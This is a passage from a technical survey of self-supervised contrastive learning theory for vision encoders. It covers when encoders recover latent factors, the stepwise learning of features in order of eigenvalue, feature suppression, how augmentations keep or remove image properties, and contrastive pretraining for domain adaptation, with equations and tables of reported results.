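If the architecture matters this much, the right augmentation should depend on it too. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reverses the usual analysis by fixing a target representation and calculating which augmentations would produce it. Different architectures needed recognisably different augmentations for the same target.

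### Why a distorted representation can have a lower loss

Zaliaduonis and colleagues ask when an encoder recovers the factors that generated an image, such as an object's position or the lighting, which is a more demanding goal than separating classes. In their model, a fixed process generates each image from a point $z$ on a sphere, and a positive pair comes from two points, $z$ and $\tilde z$. The encoder receives only the images and maps them to points on another sphere of the same dimension. It is faithful if its outputs are the original points after a single rotation or reflection, because this preserves all distances between them.

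Faithful recovery requires what they call the diversity condition. For almost every $z$, the partner $\tilde z$ must have some chance of landing in any region $A$ of the sphere where images occur:

$$P(z \in A) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(\tilde z \in A \mid z) > 0$$

A partner density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z)$, with $\kappa$ a positive constant, satisfies this condition, for example, because it is higher for nearby points but positive everywhere. If the points are also spread evenly over the sphere and the number of negatives grows without limit, every minimiser of InfoNCE is faithful.

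Real augmentations rarely meet the diversity condition, since no crop or colour change turns a dog into a cat, and most users would not want one that did. The guarantee for the augmentation graph requires positive pairs to stay within a class nearly always, while the diversity condition requires them to reach everywhere at least occasionally. Both can hold only if cross-class pairs are possible but very rare.

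Suppose now that the augmentation never changes some of the factors. Write $z = (u, v)$, where $u$ is the part that both views share and $v$ is the part that varies. Consider an encoder that multiplies $v$ by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and rescales the result to length 1. The similarity of a positive pair becomes

$$\frac{\|u\|^2 + \lambda^2\, v^\top \tilde v}{\|u\|^2 + \lambda^2 \|v\|^2}$$

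For example, let $u$ have length 0.6 and $v$ length 0.8, with 60 degrees between $v$ and $\tilde v$. A faithful encoder gives the pair a similarity of 0.68. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the similarity rises to about 0.70, because the factor that differs between the two views has less weight. Squeezing the sphere also spreads the outputs less evenly, which raises the other part of the loss. But an even spread is a stationary point of that part, so a small squeeze barely raises it, while the gain in similarity is proportional to the squeeze. A slightly distorted encoder therefore has a lower loss than any faithful one.

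Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested this on an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, using five artificial processes to turn points into data. To break the condition, they held the first coordinate fixed within each positive pair. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variance in the true coordinates that a linear function of the encoder's output explains. The general encoder is a plain fully connected network, and the matched encoder has the structure needed to invert the process that produced the data.

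| Process | Condition holds, general encoder | Condition fails, general encoder | Condition fails, corrected loss | Condition fails, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Patches (rotated piece by piece) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | none available |

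The spiral is an exception, though its score of 0.72 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The other scores in that column are lower than the roughly 0.33 that an encoder would get by keeping the fixed coordinate intact and discarding the two varying ones. The general encoder must therefore have scrambled the fixed coordinate as well. The training loss allows this because an encoder that ignores the varying part can place the values of the fixed coordinate anywhere on the sphere, provided that the outputs are evenly spread, much like shuffling the features of different photographs.

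The corrected loss takes its negatives only from points that share $u$ with the anchor, which in practice would be other views of the same image. Faithful encoders then minimise the loss, but so do many others. For instance, an encoder could rotate $v$ by an angle that depends on $u$. This preserves all similarities between points with the same $u$, so the corrected loss does not change, but distances between points with different $u$ are wrong. The scores of 0.60 to 0.65 are consistent with this explanation. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the correction as a theoretical diagnostic rather than a practical replacement for InfoNCE.

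The matched encoders did much better, but their designers knew the process that the encoders had to invert. Nobody can write down the inverse of the process that produces real photographs, and a convolutional network builds in only a few general facts about images. So Zaliaduonis and colleagues also ran SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. With every set of augmentations, the ResNet was the most accurate and the plain network the least accurate, and the gap between them was much wider without cropping. This agrees with what Saunshi and colleagues found when they removed cropping. The experiment doesn't directly test whether the networks recover the true factors behind a photograph, since those factors are unknown.

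A distorted representation can still be useful. If $v$ is the colour of the lighting and the task is to recognise animals, shrinking $v$ should help when the lighting changes. The distortion does harm when a later task needs $v$, or when the encoder also scrambles $u$.

### Features arrive in order of eigenvalue

A restricted class can still contain many minimisers. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) worked out which one gradient descent reaches in a simple case, a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$ trained with a simplified form of Barlow Twins, a method without negative pairs. The loss pushes the correlation between each output for one view and its counterpart for the other view towards 1, and the correlations between different outputs across the two views towards 0.

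Everything then depends on the matrix

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i x_i'^\top + x_i' x_i^\top\right)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the two views of image $i$. A direction in the data has a large eigenvalue $\gamma_j$ if it varies strongly from image to image while the two views of each image agree. When the weights start out very small, each direction stays near zero until a certain time and then quickly grows to its final size. For direction $j$, with initial size $s_j(0)$, that time is

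$$t_j = \frac{-\log\left(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j}$$

The eigenvalue affects when a direction emerges far more than the starting size does, because the starting size appears only inside the logarithm. If $s_j(0)^2$ is one millionth, a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 takes about 12 times as long to emerge as one with eigenvalue 1. When a model with ten outputs was trained on pairs of crops from 500 CIFAR-10 images, the loss started near 10 and fell by about one at each step, as the formula predicts.

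Any ten directions with positive eigenvalues would have brought this loss to zero. Training learned the ten with the largest eigenvalues, because they grow first and fill the available outputs. Simon and colleagues proved that this is also the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, since a direction with a smaller eigenvalue needs larger weights to reach the required size.

The result extends to infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like linear models on a fixed set of features. The eigenvalues then depend on the architecture as well as on the images and augmentations, so one network can learn an image property early in training that another learns late. *The SSL Interplay* (Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues, 2023) analyses how augmentation, architecture and training algorithm jointly affect performance on later tasks. According to Simon and colleagues, it also finds a preference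 for the leading eigenvectors of certain operators, but it solves for the minimisers directly and does not follow how training reaches them.

Practical networks follow the theory only in part. Simon and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and the related method VICReg. With small initial weights, all three showed clear steps in both the final outputs and the layer that researchers keep. With ordinary settings, the networks tended to learn a few features at a time. BYOL did not show the steps right away. The theory's predictions were poor when computed from the network's state before training. When computed from its state after training, they captured a little over half of the space that the learned outputs span, but this is weaker evidence than a forecast because the trained network already contains what it has learned.

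If the order holds, stopping training early leaves out the features with small eigenvalues, whether or not a later task needs them. Limiting the number of outputs has the same effect, however long training lasts. In the linear model, extra outputs add later features without removing earlier ones, so the problem HaoChen and Ma describe, where a larger encoder may drop relevant features, does not arise.

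A feature can have a large eigenvalue and still fail to predict the class after a distribution shift. The average colour of a photograph differs greatly between images and, without colour augmentation, is nearly the same in two crops of one image, so it should have a large eigenvalue and the network should learn it early. The network may learn the shape of a small object much later, even if shape predicts the class better in a new domain.

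We can calculate what this kind of training would do in the hypercube example with a misleading eleventh number. The first number is the label, and the eleventh equals it throughout the training data. The augmentation leaves the first number unchanged and shrinks the eleventh by a random amount, half on average. The leading direction of $\Gamma$ then combines them in the proportion 2 to 1 and has eigenvalue 1.25, larger than any other. If the eleventh number later becomes independent of the label, the first still determines the sign of the combination, so accuracy stays at 100%. If the augmentation had left both numbers unchanged, the proportion would be 1 to 1. They would cancel whenever they disagreed, and accuracy would fall to 75%. A network that can take signs could still represent either encoder from the earlier example, but the linear model learns a mixture of the two numbers, and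 the augmentation affects how accurate that mixture remains when the eleventh number no longer matches the label.

### How an easy feature crowds out others

In this linear model, an easy feature takes up one output, and the model then learns the next feature. With InfoNCE, an easy feature can stop the model from learning the others at all. Chen, Luo and Li (2021) called this feature suppression in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* and demonstrated it with images in which they controlled the competing features.

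One experiment added a random number to each image in extra channels, using the same number in both views. A few bits were enough to damage the image features, and with more bits the encoder learned almost nothing but the number. With SimCLR's 8,190 negatives and a ten-bit number, which has 1,024 possible values, only about eight negatives share the anchor's number. An encoder that perfectly separated images with different numbers would therefore reduce the loss from 9.01 to about 2.2 without using the photograph. The gradient of InfoNCE is proportional to the probability still assigned to wrong candidates, so a few more bits would leave almost no gradient to drive further learning. Hash pixels, with 128 bits, are an extreme case.

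Their other experiment used something closer to real image content than random numbers. They placed handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs so that both views of a photograph contained the same digit. As they used more distinct digit images, the digit identified its photograph better, and the features became better for recognising digits and worse for recognising ImageNet classes. When an image contained two digits of different sizes, the larger one suppressed the smaller. A large, distinctive background could suppress a small animal in a photograph in the same way.

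An encoder can't tell two images apart by a feature they share, so harder negatives may push it to learn other features. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?*, varied the difficulty through the temperature and the choice of negatives, on images with several known features. Harder negatives improved some features but worsened others that the encoder had represented well before, and no single level of difficulty was best for all of them. Robinson and colleagues also proved that an encoder can suppress a feature and still minimise the loss. Saunshi and colleagues note that this proof assumes features of fixed length, very many negatives and evenly distributed latent factors, none of which their own shuffling argument requires.

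Robinson and colleagues' remedy, called implicit feature modification, changes the feature vectors during training instead of the images. It moves the partner's vector away from the anchor by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and each negative's vector towards it by the same amount. For features of length 1, the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

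where $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the original similarities. This weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to tell the images apart, so that it has more to gain from additional features. The formula has the same value as one in which every negative counts $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or about 1.5 times for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Robinson and colleagues found less suppression and better results on photographs and medical images.

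The method favours a wider range of features, but it contains no information about which of them will still predict the label in a new domain. Augmentation can supply some of that information. For example, randomly changing an image's colours makes colour less useful for matching two views of it.

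## Which image properties does an augmentation keep, and which does it remove?

Chen and colleagues tested how much colour matters when they designed SimCLR. They cropped both views of each photograph, then applied one or two further changes, such as blur, noise, rotation or colour distortion, to one view. The network could match the views almost perfectly when they used only one kind of change, but its features were poor. Combining changes made the views harder to match and the features much better, and cropping with colour distortion worked especially well.

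Their explanation is that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours even when they show different things. A crop of the dog's head and a crop of its hind legs may both be half brown and half green. Chen and colleagues compared histograms of pixel intensities for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms were enough to tell the photographs apart. So the network could have matched crops by colour, though this doesn't prove that it did.

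They then varied the strength of the colour distortion used to train a ResNet-50. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe on SimCLR's features and, for comparison, of a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary supervision.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 strength | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 strength | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 strength | 62.6 | 76.5 |
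| Full strength | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Full strength and blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |

At full strength, contrast can fall to a fifth of its original value or rise to 1.8 times that value, while at 1/8 strength it stays within 10%. But even the weakest setting turns a fifth of the views grey, so the table probably understates the cost of having no colour distortion at all. The supervised network got slightly worse with stronger distortion, perhaps because labels already discourage it from relying on a histogram. (These are small encoders from 2020, and much larger ones may need colour distortion less.)

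### The content and style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, use an idealised model of images to identify what remains when an augmentation removes a property such as colour. In this model, a fixed function $f$ turns a list of numbers $z = (c, s)$ into an image $x = f(c, s)$. The augmentation leaves the content $c$ unchanged and changes some or all of the style $s$, so the second view is $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$. The choice of augmentation therefore determines which properties count as content and which as style. Style may depend on content, as a flower's colour depends on its species.

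Suppose there are $n_c$ content variables and the encoder $g$ has the same number of outputs, each between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns smooth encoders that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\right] - H(g(x))$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. InfoNCE approaches this kind of objective as the number of negatives grows, since the numerator rewards agreement and the denominator rewards spread. Every minimiser then has the form $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its output contains everything about the content and nothing else about the style.

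The proof has two main steps. First, a minimiser can use only content, because if an output depended on style, some change of style would make the outputs for the two views differ and raise the first term above zero. Second, a minimiser must use all $n_c$ content variables, because it could not spread its $n_c$ outputs evenly over the space with fewer.

Besides unchanging content, the theorem assumes that the function $f$ is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and that the variables are continuous with a density that is positive almost everywhere. It also assumes that each style variable has some chance of changing and, when it changes, can reach every value in some region around its old one. These conditions are weaker than the diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, which requires every factor to vary. The conclusion is also weaker, because an invertible $h$ can bend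 and mix the content variables until a linear classifier can't separate the classes. Shuffling the features of different photographs did similar damage without losing any information about which photograph was which.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the features with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when all variables were independent but 0.80 when style depended on content. A flower's colour could therefore still be guessed from its species even if the features were invariant to colour, although the encoder could not use colour to identify the species.

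### Real augmentations on rendered objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested actual augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained encoders with InfoNCE, then tried to predict each factor from the features. The class column below gives the accuracy of a linear classifier (chance is 0.14), and the other columns give $R^2$. For the last two rows, they re-rendered the scene with new factors instead of altering the image.

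| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| New hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| New positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

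With small crops as the only augmentation, the encoder learned the background colour perfectly and nothing useful about the object, the shortcut Chen and colleagues suspected. Adding colour distortion removed the background colour from the representation and raised class accuracy from chance to 100%.

The class never changes between views, so according to the theorem it should survive in every row. It did whenever the views came from re-rendering, but not always when they came from image-level changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trace the failures to assumptions that image-level changes break. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer never would, which adds new factors that the encoder may learn in place of the class. Rotating a picture changes the object's position along with its rotation, so the style variables don't vary independently. The experiments also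 depart from the theorem's assumptions because the class is discrete, and because practical training uses a limited number of negatives and may not reach the optimum.

Cropping and colour distortion together appear to keep more than the object's class, although *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* concludes that they isolate the class as the only content. The position of the spotlight, which is independent of the class, could still be predicted from the representation with an $R^2$ of 0.93. This makes sense, because cropping a picture doesn't change which side of the object is lit. The object's position was unpredictable with small crops alone but had an $R^2$ of 0.69 when colour distortion was added to the same crops, so cropping can't have been what removed it. More likely, the representation trained with crops alone encoded the background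 colour instead, as in the feature suppression experiments of Chen, Luo and Li.

For photographs, the assumption that augmentation preserves the class is only approximately true. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that applying some common augmentations repeatedly eventually turns any picture entirely black or white, so that images of different classes become identical.

### How much should two views share?

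Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, approach the choice of augmentation through mutual information, written $I(v_1; v_2)$, which measures how much one view reveals about the other. For a task with label $y$, their InfoMin principle selects the views that solve

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

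Two augmented views of an image should each keep all the information the image contains about the label, and otherwise share as little as possible. If they share too little, the features lack information that the task needs, and if they share too much, the features carry irrelevant detail that can make a classifier generalise worse. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the views share more information. The proof assumes that the encoder retains exactly what the views share.

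Tian and colleagues estimated the information shared by two views as $\log K$ minus the InfoNCE loss, where $K$ is the number of candidates. An augmentation that makes the loss easier to lower therefore leaves more shared information, and it can be a worse choice. In one experiment, they took two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same high-resolution photograph, with the second shifted diagonally by 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. Linear accuracy on two other collections of photographs peaked at a shift of 128. With ordinary augmentations on ImageNet, the best colour jitter had strength 1.0, and the best crops kept at least 20% of the picture. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports a peak at intermediate values. But there isn't always a peak. When Tian and colleagues made views by splitting an image into colour channels, accuracy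 rose steadily as shared information fell across all the standard colour spaces they tried.

The principle led to a stronger mix of augmentations, with which a ResNet-50 reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with SimCLR's 69.3%. But the peaks of the curves show the best setting of a particular augmentation, not the optimum that the proposition describes. At that optimum, two views would share only the label, so the shared information couldn't distinguish one terrier from another. A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most about 10 bits, whereas identifying one photograph among a million takes about 20. No crop or colour change comes close to removing everything but the label.

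We also can't tell from the number of shared bits which properties they describe. Tian and colleagues showed this with videos of a handwritten digit moving over a fixed photograph. They made the second view share only chosen factors with a later frame, and trained linear classifiers for three tasks. With ten digits and ten kinds of background, guessing either one gives an error of about 90%.

| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in locating the digit (pixels) |
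|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

The best views for one task are nearly useless for another. The last row shows another case of feature suppression. The views share all three factors, but the features describe little besides the background, which is not what we would expect from the content and style theorem.

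Good views depend on the task, so they are difficult to find automatically. Tian and colleagues trained a network to choose a colour space in which the channels shared as little information as possible. Without labels, the network usually removed too much shared information, and the results varied a lot between runs. Starting from RGB images, the learned views gave 82.4% accuracy on STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs, compared with 81.5% for the original channels. When 5,000 labelled images also guided the choice, accuracy rose to 86.0%.

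### What colour invariance costs

Colour jitter, a standard augmentation, can remove colour information that helps distinguish kinds of flower and food. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with SimSiam on STL-10, using colour jitter of various strengths. The stronger the jitter, the less information the features contained about an image's colour histogram, and the worse a linear classifier did at recognising kinds of flower and food.

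The features would lose more information if researchers kept the projection head, whose output is used to compute the training loss. In a SimCLR experiment with rotation among the augmentations, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict from the features whether a view had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The networks were right 67.6% of the time with the encoder's output but only 25.6% with the projection head's output, where guessing gives 25%. Much of the invariance therefore arises in the head, which may be why discarding it after training helps.

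In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) compared two families of augmentation by training three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that stores features of earlier images to use as negatives. The spatial encoder was trained with only cropping and flipping, the appearance encoder with only colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and the default encoder with all of these. The table gives the cosine similarity between an encoder's features before and after a change to the image, so values near 1 mean strong invariance. The last three rows use real photographs taken under different conditions.

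| Change | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Colour temperature of the light | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Illumination | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Values are comparable only within a row, because even an untrained network scores 0.81 when a picture turns grey. Encoders that gain one kind of invariance usually lose some of the other, and the default encoder tends to fall in between. Invariance to artificial changes carried over to related real ones. For example, training with crops made an encoder more invariant to a new viewpoint. The names of the changes can mislead, though, because the encoder trained on appearance changes was the least invariant to illumination. Colour jitter alters a whole picture at once, whereas a different lamp can move shadows and highlights.

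Encoders trained with the default or spatial augmentations did better on recognition tasks, while those trained with appearance augmentations did better on pose tasks. Joining the features of differently trained encoders gave consistently good results on all the tasks, but required running more than one network. This suggests that the conflict comes from requiring one set of features to be both sensitive and invariant to the same change.

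### Keeping the information that augmentation would remove

*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), describes LooC, a method that trains one encoder to support both invariance and sensitivity to an augmentation. LooC attaches several projection heads to the encoder. In one head's output, all views of an image must match, as in standard contrastive learning. Each of the other heads is assigned one augmentation, such as rotation. For the rotation head, two views of the same image are a positive pair only if they have the same rotation, and otherwise they are negatives. The shared encoder therefore has to retain the rotation angle so that this head can tell those views apart.

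Xiao and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Adding rotation to MoCo's usual augmentations reduced its accuracy at classifying images from 81.0% to 79.4%, and its accuracy at predicting how far an image had been rotated from 61.1% to 43.3%. LooC with rotation reached 80.2% on classification and 65.2% on predicting rotation. On iNaturalist, which covers 1,010 species, MoCo reached 36.2% accuracy, and the version of LooC that joins the outputs of all heads reached 46.1%.

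However, assigning heads to augmentations accounts for only about 2.5 points of that gain. On iNaturalist, ordinary MoCo with colour, rotation and texture augmentations reached 39.5%, MoCo with the same augmentations and several heads reached 43.4%, and the corresponding version of LooC reached 45.9%.

Lee and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, AugSelf, which needs no extra views. The training program already knows how it altered each view, so a small network $\phi$ can try to predict the difference from the two feature vectors. Added to SimSiam, the loss is

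$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimSiam}} + \lambda\,\left\|\phi\big(f(v_1), f(v_2)\big) - (\omega_1-\omega_2)\right\|^2$$

where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ list each view's crop position and size and the intensities of its colour changes. To predict how much more saturated one view is, $\phi$ needs features that still describe saturation. The SimSiam part can demand invariance at the same time because it acts after the projection head. The next table shows linear accuracy for a ResNet-18 pretrained on STL-10, depending on what $\phi$ had to predict.

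| Prediction added to SimSiam | STL-10 | Food | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 34.0% | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| Crop | 86.0% | 35.7% | 47.1% | 62.1% |
| Colour | 85.6% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 71.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 41.6% | 48.4% | 72.2% |

Predicting colour accounts for most of the 13-point gain on flowers, and it did not reduce accuracy on STL-10. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes, the gain on flowers was only 2.6 points, from 88.1% to 90.7%. Either that encoder had lost less colour information, or it had other cues to rely on. Adding AugSelf to MoCo also raised accuracy at recognising plant diseases, with one example per class, from 65.7% to 71.8%. Across both encoders, both methods and 11 datasets, AugSelf helped in 42 of 44 comparisons. The exceptions, both with the ResNet-50, were car models for SimSiam and aircraft for MoCo.

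AugSelf encourages a loose form of equivariance. An encoder is equivariant to a change $t$ if its features change in a predictable way, $f(t(x)) = \rho_t(f(x))$, and invariance is the special case in which $\rho_t$ is the identity. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) studies how to combine the two, and finds that separate heads for invariance and equivariance tend to learn redundant information because the tasks overlap. For example, information learned through the invariance objective can help a network infer which side of an object is lit. The paper's method shares some modules between the two tasks during pretraining and reserves others for each task, which improves transfer to other tasks.

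*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) finds that the trade-off depends on the layer. Applying the equivariance objective near the network's output raised measured equivariance but consistently lowered linear accuracy on ImageNet. The paper's method instead applies it to an intermediate layer, where the features still have a spatial layout, and applies only the invariance objective to the final layer. Moving the equivariance objective to an intermediate layer also improved the accuracy of AugSelf and the related method EquiMod. One network can therefore combine invariance and equivariance better than the earlier comparisons suggested, if the two objectives act on different layers.

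### When an invariance helps under distribution shift

Flower recognition after pretraining on other images is a new task with its own labels. Augmentations have to be judged differently when the task stays the same and the images change. Xiao and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for this case. They trained a linear classifier on the 100 ordinary ImageNet classes, then tested it without further training on ImageNet-C and on the 13 overlapping classes in ObjectNet. Their texture augmentation randomly replaces an image's texture.

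| Encoder | ImageNet, 100 classes | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 81.0% | 29.2% | 48.2% |
| LooC with rotation | 80.2% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| LooC with texture | 81.0% | 30.1% | 51.3% |
| LooC with both | 79.4% | 33.3% | 46.5% |

Rotation augmentation helped on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles, and texture augmentation helped on ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur disturb fine detail. In-distribution accuracy differs by less than two points, so these gains don't come from a better model overall.

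Rotation augmentation also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.5 points, although noise doesn't change an object's orientation. Xiao and colleagues point out that most objects in these classes rarely appear rotated, so orientation is a useful clue to an object's class. Orientation remains reliable under noise when other clues fail, so an encoder that represents it weakly has less usable information. An invariance can therefore lower accuracy even when the task is unchanged, if it removes a clue that the shift would have left intact.

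Preserving more image properties can either raise or lower accuracy out of distribution. Xiao and colleagues trained a LooC encoder with colour, rotation and texture augmentations, then compared classifiers that used different subsets of its features. With only the features meant to be invariant to all three augmentations, accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary photographs and 48.0% on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. Adding the texture-dependent features raised the first figure to 80.3% but lowered the second to 44.1%, because the classifier had learned to rely on texture, which helped on its training images. Adding the rotation-dependent features instead raised both figures, to 81.5% and 52.6%.

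Preserving colour carries the same risk. It helps a new classifier tell similar flowers apart, but it also lets a classifier trained on cows in fields rely on green. More generally, von Kügelgen and colleagues say that style can improve predictions as long as it stays correlated with the label, but that using content alone is optimal if style may change in the most harmful way possible.

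## When do labels from one domain carry over to another that was seen only without labels?

A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of new slides, but a pathologist has to label each one by hand. Unlabelled images from a new domain are often plentiful, and an encoder can train on them. In unsupervised domain adaptation, researchers have labelled images from one domain (the source) and only unlabelled images from another (the target), and they want a classifier that is accurate on the target.

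In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained an encoder with a contrastive loss on unlabelled images from both domains, then trained it and a classifier on the source labels. The pretraining does not identify a sketched clock and a photographed clock as the same kind of object. According to their theory, labels can still carry over if augmentation links the two clocks more strongly than it links a sketched clock to a photographed butterfly.

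### Two clocks and two butterflies

Their smallest example has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. Augmentation can turn any of the four into any other, which sounds odd for whole pictures. But a crop may keep as little as 8% of an image, which can blur the line between classes, and colour changes can blur the line between photographs and sketches. Suppose the probabilities are these (the numbers are invented):

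| What the augmentation changes | Result for the clock sketch | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Clock sketch | 0.60 |
| Domain only | Clock photo | 0.20 |
| Class only | Butterfly sketch | 0.15 |
| Both | Butterfly photo | 0.05 |

Training draws one of the four images at random and makes two views of it. The probability that the first view is a clock sketch and the second a clock photo is

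$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.05\right) = 0.06375$$

The first product covers the cases where the original shows a clock, and the second covers the cases where it shows a butterfly. The same calculation gives $\beta = 0.05$ for two views that differ only in class, $\gamma = 0.03$ for two that differ in both class and domain, and $\rho = 0.10625$ for two that share both.

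These four numbers are the edge weights of the augmentation graph, whose eigenvectors in this example are simple patterns of signs. The last column shows the result of swapping the probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, so that augmentation changes both class and domain more often than it changes the domain alone.

| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | After the swap |
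|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.0225 | 0.09 |

An encoder with three outputs that minimises the spectral loss keeps the three directions with the largest eigenvalues. With the original probabilities, it drops the mixed direction. The two sketches then differ only along the class direction, so a maximum-margin classifier trained on them uses only that direction and labels both photographs correctly.

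After the swap, the encoder drops the class direction and keeps the mixed one. The classifier still labels both sketches correctly but now mislabels both photographs. Testing on more sketches wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding labels for the photographs wouldn't fully solve it, because no linear classifier on these features can get more than three of the four images right.

Adding a fourth output would not change either outcome. The classifier would then use the class and mixed directions together, and its score for the clock photo would be proportional to the difference between their eigenvalues, $2(\alpha - \gamma)$. This difference is 0.0675 with the original probabilities and −0.0675 after the swap. In this example, therefore, labels carry over when $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$.

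### The general theorem, and why the domain stays visible

For the general case, Shen and colleagues assume $r$ classes, two domains and $n$ images for each combination of class and domain. They draw the graph at random. Two images share an edge with probability $\rho$ if they agree in class and domain, $\alpha$ if only the domain differs, $\beta$ if only the class differs, and $\gamma$ if both differ. The theorem requires $\rho > \max\{\alpha,\beta\}$ and $\min\{\alpha,\beta\} > \gamma$. The encoder has $r+1$ outputs, enough for one constant direction, one for the domain and $r-1$ for the classes. If $n$ is large enough, a linear classifier trained on source labels has, with probability at least 0.999, a target error of at most

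$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta^4\,\left(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma\right)^2\, n}\right)\cdot \mathrm{poly}(r)$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty on the classifier's weights. The proof first solves the average graph, whose eigenvectors follow the same pattern as in the four-image example, and then shows that a large random graph stays close to its average. Since $\eta$ has to be below $(\alpha-\gamma)/(8r\rho)$, halving both gaps makes the best available bound about 64 times as large. The theorem therefore gives little assurance when same-class links between the domains are only slightly stronger than the others.

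Class and domain have interchangeable roles in this model, so the same argument also proves that a linear classifier can predict the domain from the features with low error.

This goes against the usual approach to domain adaptation, which tries to remove information about the domain from the features. A domain adversarial neural network (DANN), for example, trains its encoder so that a second classifier can't tell source features from target features, in the hope that a classifier that works on the source will then work on the target too. But an encoder could group clock sketches with butterfly photos, and butterfly sketches with clock photos. A classifier trained on the sketches would then mislabel every photo, even though the features no longer reveal the domain.

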